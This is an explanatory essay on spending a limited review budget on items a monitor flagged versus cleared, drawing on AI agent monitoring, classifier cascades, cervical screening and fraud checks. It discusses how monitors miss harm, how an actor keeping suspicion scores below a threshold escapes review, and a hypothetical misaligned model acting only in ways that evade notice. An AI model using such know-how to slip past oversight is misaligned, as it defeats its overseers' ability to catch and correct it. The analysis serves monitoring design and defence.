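# Spending a limited audit budget: items a monitor flagged versus items it cleared

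## The choice between reviewing flagged items and reviewing cleared ones

Many organisations have to check far more material than people can read, so they often check it in two stages. First, a monitor, which may be a person, a laboratory test or a piece of software, gives every item a suspicion score. Items that reach a set threshold are flagged, and the rest are cleared. Reviewers who are slower and more expensive, but make fewer mistakes, then re-examine some of the items. This is called second-stage review, and the audit budget is the number of these reviews the organisation can pay for in a given period. The budget usually covers only a tiny fraction of the items, so the organisation has to decide whether to review flagged items, most of which may be harmless, or cleared items, a few of which may be harmful.

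Companies that develop AI face this choice when they monitor the AI agents their staff use. These agents carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision, and the companies worry that one might sabotage something. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual safeguard. After the agents have acted, a separate AI model reads transcripts of what they did and flags suspicious activity. People then examine the flags and decide how to respond.

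Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company used an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read transcripts of internal work by its newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. One version of this monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. Software then filtered out common kinds of false alarm, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about a later report from the company, gives the same weekly figure.

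Medicine has sent flagged cases on for expert review for decades. In a Pap test, a laboratory examines cells from the cervix for cancer or precancerous changes. A cytologist, a technician trained to read the slides, looks first. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at a large commercial laboratory in the United States. If the cytologist finds nothing wrong, they report the slide as negative and no pathologist sees it. Slides with abnormal cells or harmless-looking reactive changes go to a pathologist, a doctor who makes the final diagnosis. Of 1,500 consecutive cases there, 93.5% had a negative final result. *Informatics applied to cytology* (2008) notes that most Pap results rest on a cytologist's judgement alone.

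Each of these systems also has a default action for items nobody reviews. If a slide is cleared, the patient gets a normal result. If a transcript is cleared, it goes unread and the agent's actions stand.

In trusted monitoring, a method from AI safety research, a weaker model that developers trust scores the work of a stronger model that they do not trust, and people audit a small share of that work. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the method briefly and says that the audits go to the outputs with high suspicion scores.

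Review can have more than two stages, and the later reviewers need not be human. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes running cheap, limited monitors first and slower, more reliable ones on whatever looks like a problem. In a 2026 search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. In all these designs, the later stages mostly review flagged items. There is a good arithmetical reason for this, but explaining its limits requires a few definitions.

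### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Every item is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or clears it, so there are four possible outcomes. A harmful item that the monitor flags is a hit, or true positive, and a harmless item that it flags is a false alarm, or false positive. A harmful item that it clears is a miss, or false negative, and a harmless item that it clears is a correct clearance, or true negative. "Harmful" here covers a slide with diseased cells as well as a transcript of sabotage.

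Five rates come out of these counts, and they are easy to confuse because they divide by different things:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- The false omission rate is the share of cleared items that are harmful.

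Epidemiologists call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value," as *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians* explains.

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how a monitor performs on items already known to be harmful or harmless, such as labelled test examples. A reviewer deciding what to open next knows only the monitor's verdict. The chance that a randomly drawn item is harmful is the precision for the flagged pile and the false omission rate for the cleared pile. Both depend on prevalence, so a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate will have much lower precision in a stream where harm is rare.

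Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful items but also causes more false alarms. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and call for an audit whenever the score reaches the threshold. An operator can adjust the threshold to the number of false alarms that people have time to review. If the threshold were 7, an item scoring 6 would be narrowly cleared, while an item scoring 1 would be a confident negative, meaning a cleared item whose score is far below the threshold.

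Pramod and colleagues also include the audit budget in their mathematics. They assume that an operator has a fixed amount of attention for false alarms, and they look for the monitor with the best detection within that limit, which they set at a false-positive rate below 10%. They avoid measures that shift with prevalence, because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but it assigns the whole budget to flagged items without considering whether to review cleared ones.

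### A running example

Suppose that a stream holds 1,000,000 items and that 100 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.01%. The monitor has a recall of 80% and flags 1% of harmless items. These four numbers determine the remaining counts and rates, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* shows in general form.

Of the 100 harmful items, the monitor flags 80 and clears 20. The other 999,900 items are harmless. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999, and correctly clears the remaining 989,901.

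| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,079 flagged items, 80 are harmful, which gives a precision of about 0.8%, or 1 in 126. Of the 989,921 cleared items, 20 are harmful, which gives a false omission rate of about 0.002%, or 1 in roughly 49,500.

The monitor's 20 misses are a fifth of all the harmful items in the stream but less than 0.01% of the items it clears. The second figure is little evidence that the monitor works well, since if it cleared every item without looking, only 0.01% of the cleared items would be harmful.

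Suppose the organisation has an audit budget of 2,000 reviews and, for simplicity, that a review always reaches the right answer. If reviewers draw all 2,000 items at random from the flagged group, they can expect to find 2,000 × 80 / 10,079, or about 16, harmful items. If they draw all 2,000 from the cleared group, they can expect to find 2,000 × 20 / 989,921, or about 0.04. If a new stream of this kind arrived every week, reviewers who read only cleared items would wait, on average, nearly six months to find one harmful item that the monitor missed.

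A review of a flagged item is thus almost 400 times as likely to turn up something harmful. Where does that factor come from? It helps to work with odds, the number of harmful items for each harmless one. Divide the odds in the flagged group by the odds in the cleared group and the prevalence cancels out, leaving

[recall / (1 − recall)] × [(1 − false-positive rate) / false-positive rate].

For this monitor, the odds ratio is (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 4 × 99 = 396. When harmful items are rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the ratio of precision to false omission rate is also close to 396. If harmful items were ten times as common, their share of both the flagged and the cleared items would rise about tenfold, and the ratio would stay about the same.

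The gap does depend on the quality of the monitor. For a poor monitor, with a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the ratio falls to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. Reviewing 2,000 random flagged items would then find about 0.4 harmful ones, compared with 0.18 for the same number of cleared items. The better the monitor, the greater the advantage of reviewing flagged items, but the organisation may not know how good its monitor is in daily use.

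### What a review can buy

A review can catch the item in question, help measure how often the monitor misses, and deter someone who chooses where to hide. The example so far has counted only finds, which reflects the first of these purposes. The best place to spend the budget depends on the purpose.

If the purpose is to catch harmful items, reviewing the flagged group is much the better choice in this example, provided that a review changes what happens next. That depends on the default action. In the offline monitoring that GovAI describes, a flag does nothing until a person reads the transcript and responds, so a flagged case of sabotage that nobody reads has much the same effect as a miss. If the system instead blocks whatever it flags automatically, the 80 harmful items in the flagged group are already stopped. Reviewing that group would mostly release harmless items from among the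 9,999 false alarms, which may be well worth doing but would prevent no further harm. All the harm still getting through would come from the 20 misses.

Reviewing flagged items can measure the monitor's precision but not its recall. Suppose reviewers read all 10,079 flagged items and find the 80 harmful ones. They now know the precision exactly, but recall also depends on how many harmful items the monitor cleared. Recall is 80% if it cleared 20 and under 4% if it cleared 2,000, and the reviewers would find the same 80 in either case.

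Reviewing a random sample of cleared items can help show whether the monitor is missing a large number of items it should have flagged. Suppose it cleared about a million items and reviewers check 2,000 of them. If the monitor missed 20 items, the reviewers would most likely find none. If it missed 2,000, they would find about four on average, and would find none only about one time in fifty. Finding none is therefore decent evidence that the monitor is not missing items on that scale, even though the review caught nothing. It is much weaker evidence about whether the monitor missed 20 items or 200.

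Cytology laboratories reread a share of negative slides, and *Informatics applied to cytology* treats the results as data on how often each cytologist misses disease. Anthropic had researchers read transcripts that other models had already scored. The researchers chose a substantial minority of these without using the scores, for example by random sampling or text searches.

Deterrence works only on those who can respond to the prospect of review. That includes a person filing a tax return and perhaps an AI system that understands how its developer monitors it, but not a microscope slide. Such an actor cares about the chance of being caught and the penalty that would follow. The number of harmful items reviewers found last month matters only as a clue to that chance. If reviewers never open cleared items, anyone who can keep a score below the threshold runs no risk of being caught at the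 second stage. Spreading 2,000 reviews at random over the cleared group gives each item about a 1 in 495 chance of review. That chance is small for a single act, but it adds up for someone who has to act many times, and it may be enough to deter if the penalty is severe.

Deterrence can also make the measurements misleading. Anthropic raises the possibility that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, decides it cannot risk being caught. Such a model might do nothing harmful, or might act only in ways that would escape notice for many months. The flagged items would look reassuring in both cases, but the reassurance would be justified only if the model was doing nothing harmful. Anthropic thinks this scenario is very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

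## Working out what one more review is worth

Counting finds treats every find as equally valuable and every review as equally costly. To decide where the next review should go, an organisation needs four quantities: the chance that the current decision about an item is wrong, the loss that correcting it would avert, the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake, and the cost of the review. Together they give a marginal rule, meaning a rule for valuing one more review:

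value per unit of cost = chance the decision is wrong × loss averted × chance the reviewer notices ÷ cost.

The current decision is the item's default action. With a fixed budget, reviewers should start with the items where a review is worth most and work down until the budget runs out. If the organisation can buy as many reviews as it likes, it should continue as long as the next review averts more loss than it costs.

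*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a version of this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Say that the software has read an entry correctly with probability q, that an error would cost L, that a review costs c, and that r is the probability of the entry still being wrong after review. Accepting the entry without review loses (1 − q)L on average, while reviewing it loses c + rL. Review is therefore the better choice when

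1 − q > r + c/L.

If reviewers notice a fixed share of errors and never make a correct entry wrong, this condition holds exactly when the value in the first formula is greater than 1.

Reviewers sometimes change a correct entry to a wrong one, and r includes those mistakes too. These mistakes matter most where errors are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly condemn one harmless item in 1,000. If they read 2,000 random cleared items in the running example, they can expect to condemn two harmless items and catch only 0.04 harmful ones. The review could still be worthwhile, but only if missing a harmful item does far more damage than condemning a harmless one.

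Social media companies use a rough form of the rule. Meta ranks posts for review by how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break its policies. Severity and speed stand in for the loss, and the likelihood of a violation is the chance that leaving the post up is a mistake.

### The default action decides which mistakes a review can fix

A review changes the outcome only if it overturns the default action, so the chance that the default is wrong depends on what that action is.

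Suppose first that the system blocks every flagged item unless a reviewer releases it. The only mistakes in the flagged group are false alarms, which make up 99.2% of it in the running example. If reviewers read 2,000 random flagged items and make no errors, they will release about 1,984 harmless items and stop no additional harm. The other 16 or so are harmful, and any that a reviewer mistakes for harmless will get through. To stop more harm, reviewers have to open cleared items, of which only about one in 49,500 is harmful.

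Reviewing a random flagged item is about 49,100 times as likely to fix a mistake as reviewing a random cleared one, so reviewing the cleared item is worth more only if a miss costs the organisation over 49,100 times as much as a wrongly blocked item. If a wrong block costs $10 in delay, a miss would have to cost more than $491,000. That is implausible for a spam filter but might be realistic for a system that guards a company's main database.

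Now suppose that flagged items pass unless a reviewer confirms that they are harmful. Reviewing a false alarm then changes nothing, but reviewing a hit stops real harm. The chance of stopping harm is 80 / 10,079 for a random flagged review and 20 / 989,921 for a random cleared one, a ratio of about 393. (The 396 given earlier was a ratio of odds.)

Judged by catches alone, reviewing random cleared items is better than reviewing flagged ones only if the average miss does more than 393 times as much harm as the average flagged hit. Misses might do somewhat more harm, for instance if the monitor catches clumsy attempts and misses skilled ones. But both groups come from the same stream, so a 393-fold gap would need a special explanation.

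Many systems mix the two defaults. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that may remove a post it rates as nearly certain to break the rules, and otherwise queues the post for human review. Reviewers could get harmful posts taken down by checking the queue, but checking the removed posts could only restore some of them.

The loss a review averts also depends on when the review happens. Pramod and colleagues give the example of a user who leads an AI agent through a phishing scheme. At message 25, the agent commits to sending the fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A flag at message 71 is correct but too late to stop the theft. If people read transcripts days later, a review's value is limited to the damage they can still undo and the future harm they can prevent using what they learn.

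### When the flagged items run out

The figure of 393 assumes that a cleared item takes no longer to review than a flagged one and that the reviewer is just as likely to notice harm in it. A flag often makes review faster and harm easier to notice, since it can point to the suspicious part.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives figures for every part of this calculation. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. The study simulates staff checking cases before payment, and a mistaken payment goes out unless they correct it.

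Chohlas-Wood assumes that an AI system flags specific discrepancies in a case and that 80% of its flags are real errors. A reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. In a case without a flag, the reviewer searches one part of the case, such as everything about earned income. Each search takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time if there is an error. An hour spent on flags therefore corrects about 7.7 errors, while an hour of searching would succeed three times even if every part searched contained an error. If the same times and success rates applied in the running example, a miss would have to be about 1,260 times as bad as a flagged hit, rather than 393 times.

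In the simulation, checking only the flagged cases brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold below it, including California. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags after correcting what they could, and the state was still over the threshold. The AI system could not flag errors that left no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. When reviewers checked the flags first and then searched unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rated riskiest, 26 jurisdictions got below the threshold. Using the risk model alone worked in 25, but at the median it cost about seven times as much as the combination.

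These results depend on the assumptions, and the ability of AI to find SNAP errors is largely untested. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the system could detect fewer kinds of error, flags alone were enough in only 14 jurisdictions, while the combination still worked in 25. The marginal rule explains why the combination worked in more places. Reviewing an average flag was worth much more than searching an average unflagged case, but once reviewers had checked every flag, only unflagged cases were left to review. In the running example, by contrast, a budget of 2,000 is far too small to check all 10,079 flags.

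### The audit budget as a cap on false alarms

If the monitor flags more items than reviewers can read, the organisation can also raise the monitor's threshold until the number of flags matches what they can read. Pramod and colleagues use a cap on the false-positive rate as their audit budget for this reason.

The budget limits how many items can be flagged in total, including harmful ones. When harm is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so a cap on false alarms is almost the same limit. Such a cap is also practical because an operator can set the threshold using only harmless examples, without knowing how common harm is.

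In the running example, reviewers can read 2,000 items, which would cover every flag if the monitor's false-positive rate were about 0.2%. The actual rate is 1%, so the monitor produces five times as many flags as they can read. Suppose that raising the threshold to produce only 2,000 flags would reduce recall from 80% to 60%. Reviewers could then read every flag and find 60 harmful items, compared with about 16 if they read 2,000 of the original 10,079 flags at random. Reading the original flags in order of score, highest first, would give the same result.

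The higher threshold would also increase misses from 20 to 40. If flagged items pass unless a reviewer confirms them, the increase makes no difference, because nobody was going to read those 20 items anyway. But if the system blocks flagged items automatically, the higher threshold lets 20 more harmful items through, and setting it by the reviewers' capacity alone would be a mistake.

For some monitors, no threshold fits a small budget. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested give scores up to 10, and a threshold cannot separate items that all score 10. If 30% of harmless items score 10, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 30% of harmless items. The team could read a random sample of the tied items, but the score could not help them choose which ones.

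This happened in their tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The lowest false-positive rate was 63% for one monitor and 86% for another, well above the 10% cap. At 63%, the running example would have about 630,000 false alarms and only 2,000 reviews. In the harmless cases, the agent received the malicious instruction but refused to follow it. Both monitors judged the text given to the agent, which contained the malicious instruction whether the agent obeyed or refused. When the researchers changed the first monitor to judge the agent's actions instead, it caught 99.7% of the attacks while staying within the cap.

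### Why uncertainty misses confident errors

Another common way to spend a fixed budget is to review the items the monitor is least sure about. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use two thresholds to do this. The system clears items below the lower threshold and flags items above the upper one, and people decide everything in between.

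They treat the score p as the probability that an item is harmful and assume the scores are calibrated, so that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are harmful. To make as many correct decisions as possible, the system should clear items below 0.5 and flag those above. The chance of a mistake is then p for a cleared item and 1 − p for a flagged one. If reviewers are perfect and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this is also the value of a review. It is highest at 0.5, where the automatic decision is no better than a coin toss, and falls to 0.02 at scores of 0.02 and 0.98. The best plan is to review a band of items around 0.5 that is just wide enough to use up the budget.

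Muric and Minton do not work out the case where misses and false alarms cause different losses, but it is easy to derive. If a miss causes a loss of M and a false alarm a loss of F, the value of a review is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. It peaks where the two are equal, at p = F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the peak is at 0.01. The items most worth reviewing are then ones that look quite safe, which is a reason to review items just below the threshold even when their scores seem low.

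To estimate what a review budget could achieve, Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 items with most scores near 0 or 1. They tried 900 pairs of thresholds, ran each pair 100 times, and measured performance with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. When people reviewed 20% of the items, the best F1 was about 0.93, and further reviews brought smaller and smaller gains. On real scores from their company's software for deciding whether two records describe the same thing, F1 was above 0.985 when people reviewed less than 3% of the record pairs.

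The second result is weaker than it looks. The true matches among the real pairs were unknown, so F1 was calculated by assuming that the scores were calibrated. Suppose the software had given a score of 0.01 to a large group of pairs, and a tenth of them were matches. The calculation would have counted only 1% of them as matches, and the extra matches would not have lowered F1.

The same problem keeps uncertainty ranking from reaching confident errors, which are wrong decisions about items with scores near 0 or 1. The ranking estimates the chance of a mistake from the score itself. Suppose 100 cleared items each have a score of 0.001, and 20 of them are harmful. Reviewing one at random would have a one in five chance of finding harm, but the ranking puts that chance at one in a thousand and places these items behind every item with a less extreme score. The budget runs out before anyone reviews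 them, so nobody learns that their scores are wrong.

Uncertainty is still a good guide to many errors. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative about a specific entity, such as a person or company. On one test set, 13.2% of all its predictions were wrong, compared with 42.2% of the least-confident tenth. On another, the figures were 7.6% and 33.6%. Reviewing the least-confident tenth would therefore reach about 32% of the errors in the first set and 44% in the second. That is a large share for a tenth of the work, but more than half of the errors in both sets were among the predictions the model was more confident about.

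### Mistakes that a reviewer can repair

Some mistakes are much easier to fix than others, so even a perfect estimate of which items are wrong would not settle the order of review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank AI models' answers using a formula close to the marginal rule. They multiply the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and by its impact, then divide by the cost of review.

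The researchers tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other half contained errors they had added, such as a changed number or a claim stretched beyond its evidence. The budget covered 20% of the answers, or 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unreviewed.

Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%, but the two rankings picked different errors. With 144 reviews each, the risk ranking covered about 43 errors that the evidence was sufficient to correct, and the review-value ranking covered about 102. If errors that reviewers could not correct count as remaining, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking.

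The review-value ranking did well largely because it put easily repaired errors first. In one run, it covered 93% of the changed numbers and none of the overstretched claims. The errors with the greatest assumed impact were often hard to repair, and when the researchers weighted errors by impact, this ranking left more damage unreviewed than the risk ranking did. An organisation that can block an answer without correcting it might well prefer the risk ranking.

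The advantage is also uncertain because Park and colleagues chose the repairability values themselves, and raising the numbers behind them by 0.2 was enough to remove it. They also used fixed rules instead of human reviewers to decide what counted as repaired. Still, the study shows convincingly that two ways of spending a budget can find the same number of mistakes but fix very different numbers of them.

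### Moving reviews away from the uncertain items

In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) look directly for confident errors in intrusion detectors, which label computer network traffic as benign or as an attack. A detector can confidently label a new kind of attack as benign because its training data contained nothing similar.

Their method starts with a queue of the most uncertain items, which uses the whole budget of 10% of the traffic. It then proposes replacing a third of the queue with items from outside it. It selects items whose label from the detector, combined with the labels of connected items, forms a pattern that was unusual in the training data. In the main experiments it considers items labelled benign first, so the swap tends to move reviews from flagged items to cleared ones.

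Before making the whole swap, reviewers test it on a sample. They check random pairs, each with one proposed item and one item that would lose its place. A pair counts for the swap if the detector was wrong only about the proposed item, and against it if the detector was wrong only about the other. Reviewers go ahead once at least three pairs have counted for or against the swap and the estimated probability that the rest of it will correct more errors than keeping the original items reaches 95%. They abandon the swap if that probability drops below 5%. In the main experiments, these checks used about 5% to 7% of the audit budget.

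The table shows the average number of errors each approach corrected when the detector faced an attack missing from its training data. Trust Score is an older method that checks whether an item resembles known examples of the class the detector assigned it.

| Unseen attack | Reviews | Most uncertain items | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| DoS Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
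| RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit beat the uncertainty queue in all four cases. Trust Score beat PairAudit in two of them but did worse than the uncertainty queue in the other two. It would be hard to know in advance which ranking to trust, which is a good reason for running a small test first. On a set of physics researchers, where the proposed swap was a bad one, reviewers rejected it every time after 66 checks. The test lost about 23 corrections out of 1,120, while making the swap without a test would have lost about 257.

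For RDOS, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack but about 121 fewer on familiar traffic. Tao and Jiang count a corrected false alarm as equal to a corrected miss and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. They suggest reversing the priority, so that items labelled as attacks are reviewed first, where false alarms are the bigger worry, as in a factory where blocking normal activity could halt production. In two industrial tests, PairAudit with this reversed order again corrected more errors than the uncertainty queue.

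Errors were also far more common in these experiments than harmful items are in the running example. In the RDOS test, the unseen attack made up 35% of the traffic, and more than half of PairAudit's reviews corrected something. In the running example, the first 5% of a budget of 2,000 would cover 50 pairs. If only catching harm counted, and reviewers drew each pair at random, with one item from the flagged group and one from the cleared group, they would expect to find fewer than one harmful item in all 50 pairs, which is too few to judge any swap.

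To match random review of flagged items, a method for choosing cleared items would therefore have to narrow the 989,921 cleared items to about 2,500 without losing any of the 20 misses. A random item from those 2,500 would then be as likely to be harmful as a random flagged one.

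## Arranging the stages so that misses can still be caught

Nobody can narrow 989,921 cleared items to 2,500 by hand, but a second automated test might do part of the narrowing if it costs much less than a human review. The test can catch only those of the monitor's misses that are among the items it receives. Many systems run the second test only on items the monitor has flagged, an arrangement engineers call a classifier cascade.

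### How a cascade multiplies its rates

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a well-known early cascade for finding faces in photographs. It checked every small window of an image with a series of increasingly complex classifiers and discarded the window as soon as one rejected it. The first classifier used only two features, such as whether the area around the eyes was darker than the nose and cheeks. Viola and Jones set its threshold so low that it passed every face in a validation set, along with 40% of the windows that had no face. The full detector had 38 stages and over 6,000 features. Because the early stages discarded most windows, it evaluated only about 10 features per window on a test set with 507 faces and 75 million windows.

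Suppose a cascade has ten stages, each of which passes 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the other windows. A face has to get through all ten stages, so the cascade detects 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces. Its false-alarm rate is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. On a test set of that size, it would find about 458 of the 507 faces and raise about 440 false alarms.

Multiplying the rates works only if each rate is measured on the windows that reach that stage. Viola and Jones point out that later classifiers face harder cases than the first. A classifier that passes 30% of ordinary windows may pass far more of those that nine earlier classifiers have wrongly passed.

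The stages also do not have to share the loss of recall equally. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a cascade that stops AI agents partway through a task if they seem bound to fail. The method sets a recall target for the whole cascade and searches for the best way to divide the permitted loss among the stages. In tests, recall stayed within 0.024 of the target on average, but requiring every stage to be equally strict eliminated nearly all the savings in computation. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) shows that when thresholds are set optimally in a cascade of question-answering models, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of cost at later stages is the same at every threshold. This is close to the marginal rule for reviews. The paper also found that using more than two models added little accuracy on average, so the two-stage case is enough for most purposes.

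### The ceiling on recall

A second stage that receives only flagged items cannot recover harmful items the monitor cleared, and it may wrongly clear some that the monitor flagged. In the running example, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful items. Even a perfect second stage would leave recall at 80%, and one that catches 90% of the harmful items it receives would lower it to 72%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* measures this effect. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks its riskier actions before they run. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless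 actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that reached it. Even a perfect second stage could only reduce the overall miss rate from 17% to 6.6%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for the whole system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

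Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on a separate set of synthetic attacks later fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because the company gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. In another test, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while people approving commands by hand caught 13.6%.

Simple rules can also limit what the monitor catches. Before either stage runs, auto mode automatically allows some actions, such as reading files and editing those inside the project. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any that would permit arbitrary code to run, because they would let some of the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

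A first stage that lacks essential information can limit a whole cascade to catching almost no violations. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that check each action of a security-testing agent before it runs. The agents had permission to test some systems and not others, and professional penetration testers labelled 4,897 actions as within or outside that permission. When the judges saw a general policy but not the user's request, which set out what was allowed, seven of the eight caught almost no violations. Each judge worked alone in this study, but if one of those seven had been the first stage of a cascade, even a perfect second stage could have caught almost nothing.

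### What each arrangement costs

An item is escalated when it goes on to the second stage. The average cost per item of a two-stage system is

first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost.

A first stage saves money if the share of items it settles is greater than its cost divided by the cost of the next stage. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses this condition for systems that try a cheap AI model first and use an expensive one if the answer fails a check. If a monitor costs a twentieth as much as the second test, it has to settle more than 5% of items to save money, and the monitor in the running example clears 99%.

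The condition concerns one stage at a time, so a cascade can save money overall even if one of its stages is useless. Suppose three stages cost 1, 2 and 100 per item. The first settles nothing, and the second settles 99% of what reaches it. The average cost per item is still only 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 4, which is 4% of the cost of using the last stage for everything. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* also warns that the share a stage settles can drift after launch, so operators need to keep measuring it.

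A monitor that cleared every item would look best on cost alone, so the table compares both costs and catches in the running example. The assumed costs per item are 1 unit for the monitor and 20 for the second test, which has a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1% and errors unrelated to the monitor's. Lowering the monitor's threshold is assumed to raise its recall to 95% and its false-positive rate to 10%. In the last column, people who make no mistakes carry out 2,000 reviews, starting with the group of items most likely to be harmful.

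| Arrangement | Cost per item | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items found by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1.0 | 80 | 9,999 | 16 |
| Second test on flagged items | 1.2 | 72 | 100 | 73 |
| Second test on flagged items, with a lower first threshold | 3.0 | 86 | 1,000 | 86 |
| Second test on cleared items | 20.8 | 98 | 19,898 | 16 |
| Both tests on every item | 21.0 | 98 | 19,898 | 75 |

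Using the second test on flagged items misses 8 of the 80 harmful items the monitor caught, but it cuts the number of items to review from 10,079 to 172. People can read all of those and still have 1,828 reviews left. They should use these on items that the monitor flagged and the second test cleared, because about 1 in 1,240 of those is harmful, compared with 1 in 49,500 of the items that the monitor cleared.

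Running the second test on the items the monitor cleared leaves only 2 misses, but it doesn't help the human reviewers. It flags 18 more harmful items along with 9,899 harmless ones, so reviewers would do better to keep reading the monitor's own flags. Running both tests on every item helps more because reviewers can start with the items that both tests flagged.

The ranking changes if the system blocks flagged items automatically. Each way of testing the cleared items would then stop 98 harmful items, compared with 86 for a lower first threshold. Each would also block about 18,900 more harmless items and cost about seven times as much.

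Lowering the threshold is usually the most efficient way to get more of the monitor's misses to the second test. In the example, it escalates about 90,000 more items, 15 of them harmful. A random sample of the same size from the cleared group would contain fewer than 2 harmful items. But with this method, the 5 harmful items that score below the lower threshold never reach the second test, while a random sample could include them.

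### Testing again after a positive or a negative

Medical researchers distinguish between "test if positive" designs, in which people get a second test only if the first finds something, and "test if negative" designs, in which they get one only if it doesn't. *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (Grimes, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a simulation of 1,000 women, 20 of whom had precancerous changes that screening should find. The tests were cytology, as in a Pap test, and a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most of these changes.

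Cytology alone missed 4.9 of the 20 cases and caused 95.1 false alarms. Giving women an HPV test, then cytology only if it was positive, took 117 extra tests and led to 6.4 misses and 9.6 false alarms. Reversing the order gave the same numbers of misses and false alarms, although the number of each test changed slightly. Giving cytology after a negative HPV test instead, and referring women who tested positive on either test, led to only 0.5 misses but caused 184.4 false alarms and took 883 extra tests.

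Both designs can make the second test look more accurate than it is. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results*, used an example based on a trial that offered MRI scans to women with normal mammograms. Out of every 100 cancers, they assumed that mammography would miss 31, MRI would miss 14, and both would miss 9. If every woman had an MRI, its recall would be 86%. But in a test-if-negative trial, MRI is used only on the 31 cancers that mammography missed, and it finds 22 of them, a recall of 71%.

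The trial would report a recall of 96%, even higher than 86%. Both tests missed the other 9 cancers, and Ringham and colleagues assume that only a tenth of those come to light during the study, so the investigators would count 22 cancers found out of 22.9 known. An organisation can overestimate recall in the same way if it runs a second test on cleared items and judges that test only by the harm that eventually comes to light.

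Measuring the second test on flagged items also gives too high a figure. With the same numbers, mammography finds 69 of the 100 cancers, and MRI would find 64 of those 69 (93%) but only 71% of the 31 that mammography missed. A second stage's record on flagged items is likewise a poor guide to how it would do on cleared ones.

### How overlapping errors shrink the gain

Some cancers are hard to see with either method, so MRI does worse on the cancers that mammography missed. In the table, the miss rates stay at 31% and 14%, and only the overlap between the errors changes.

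| Overlap between the two tests' misses | Cancers missed by both, per 100 | Extra cancers found by the second test | Share of the first test's misses found |
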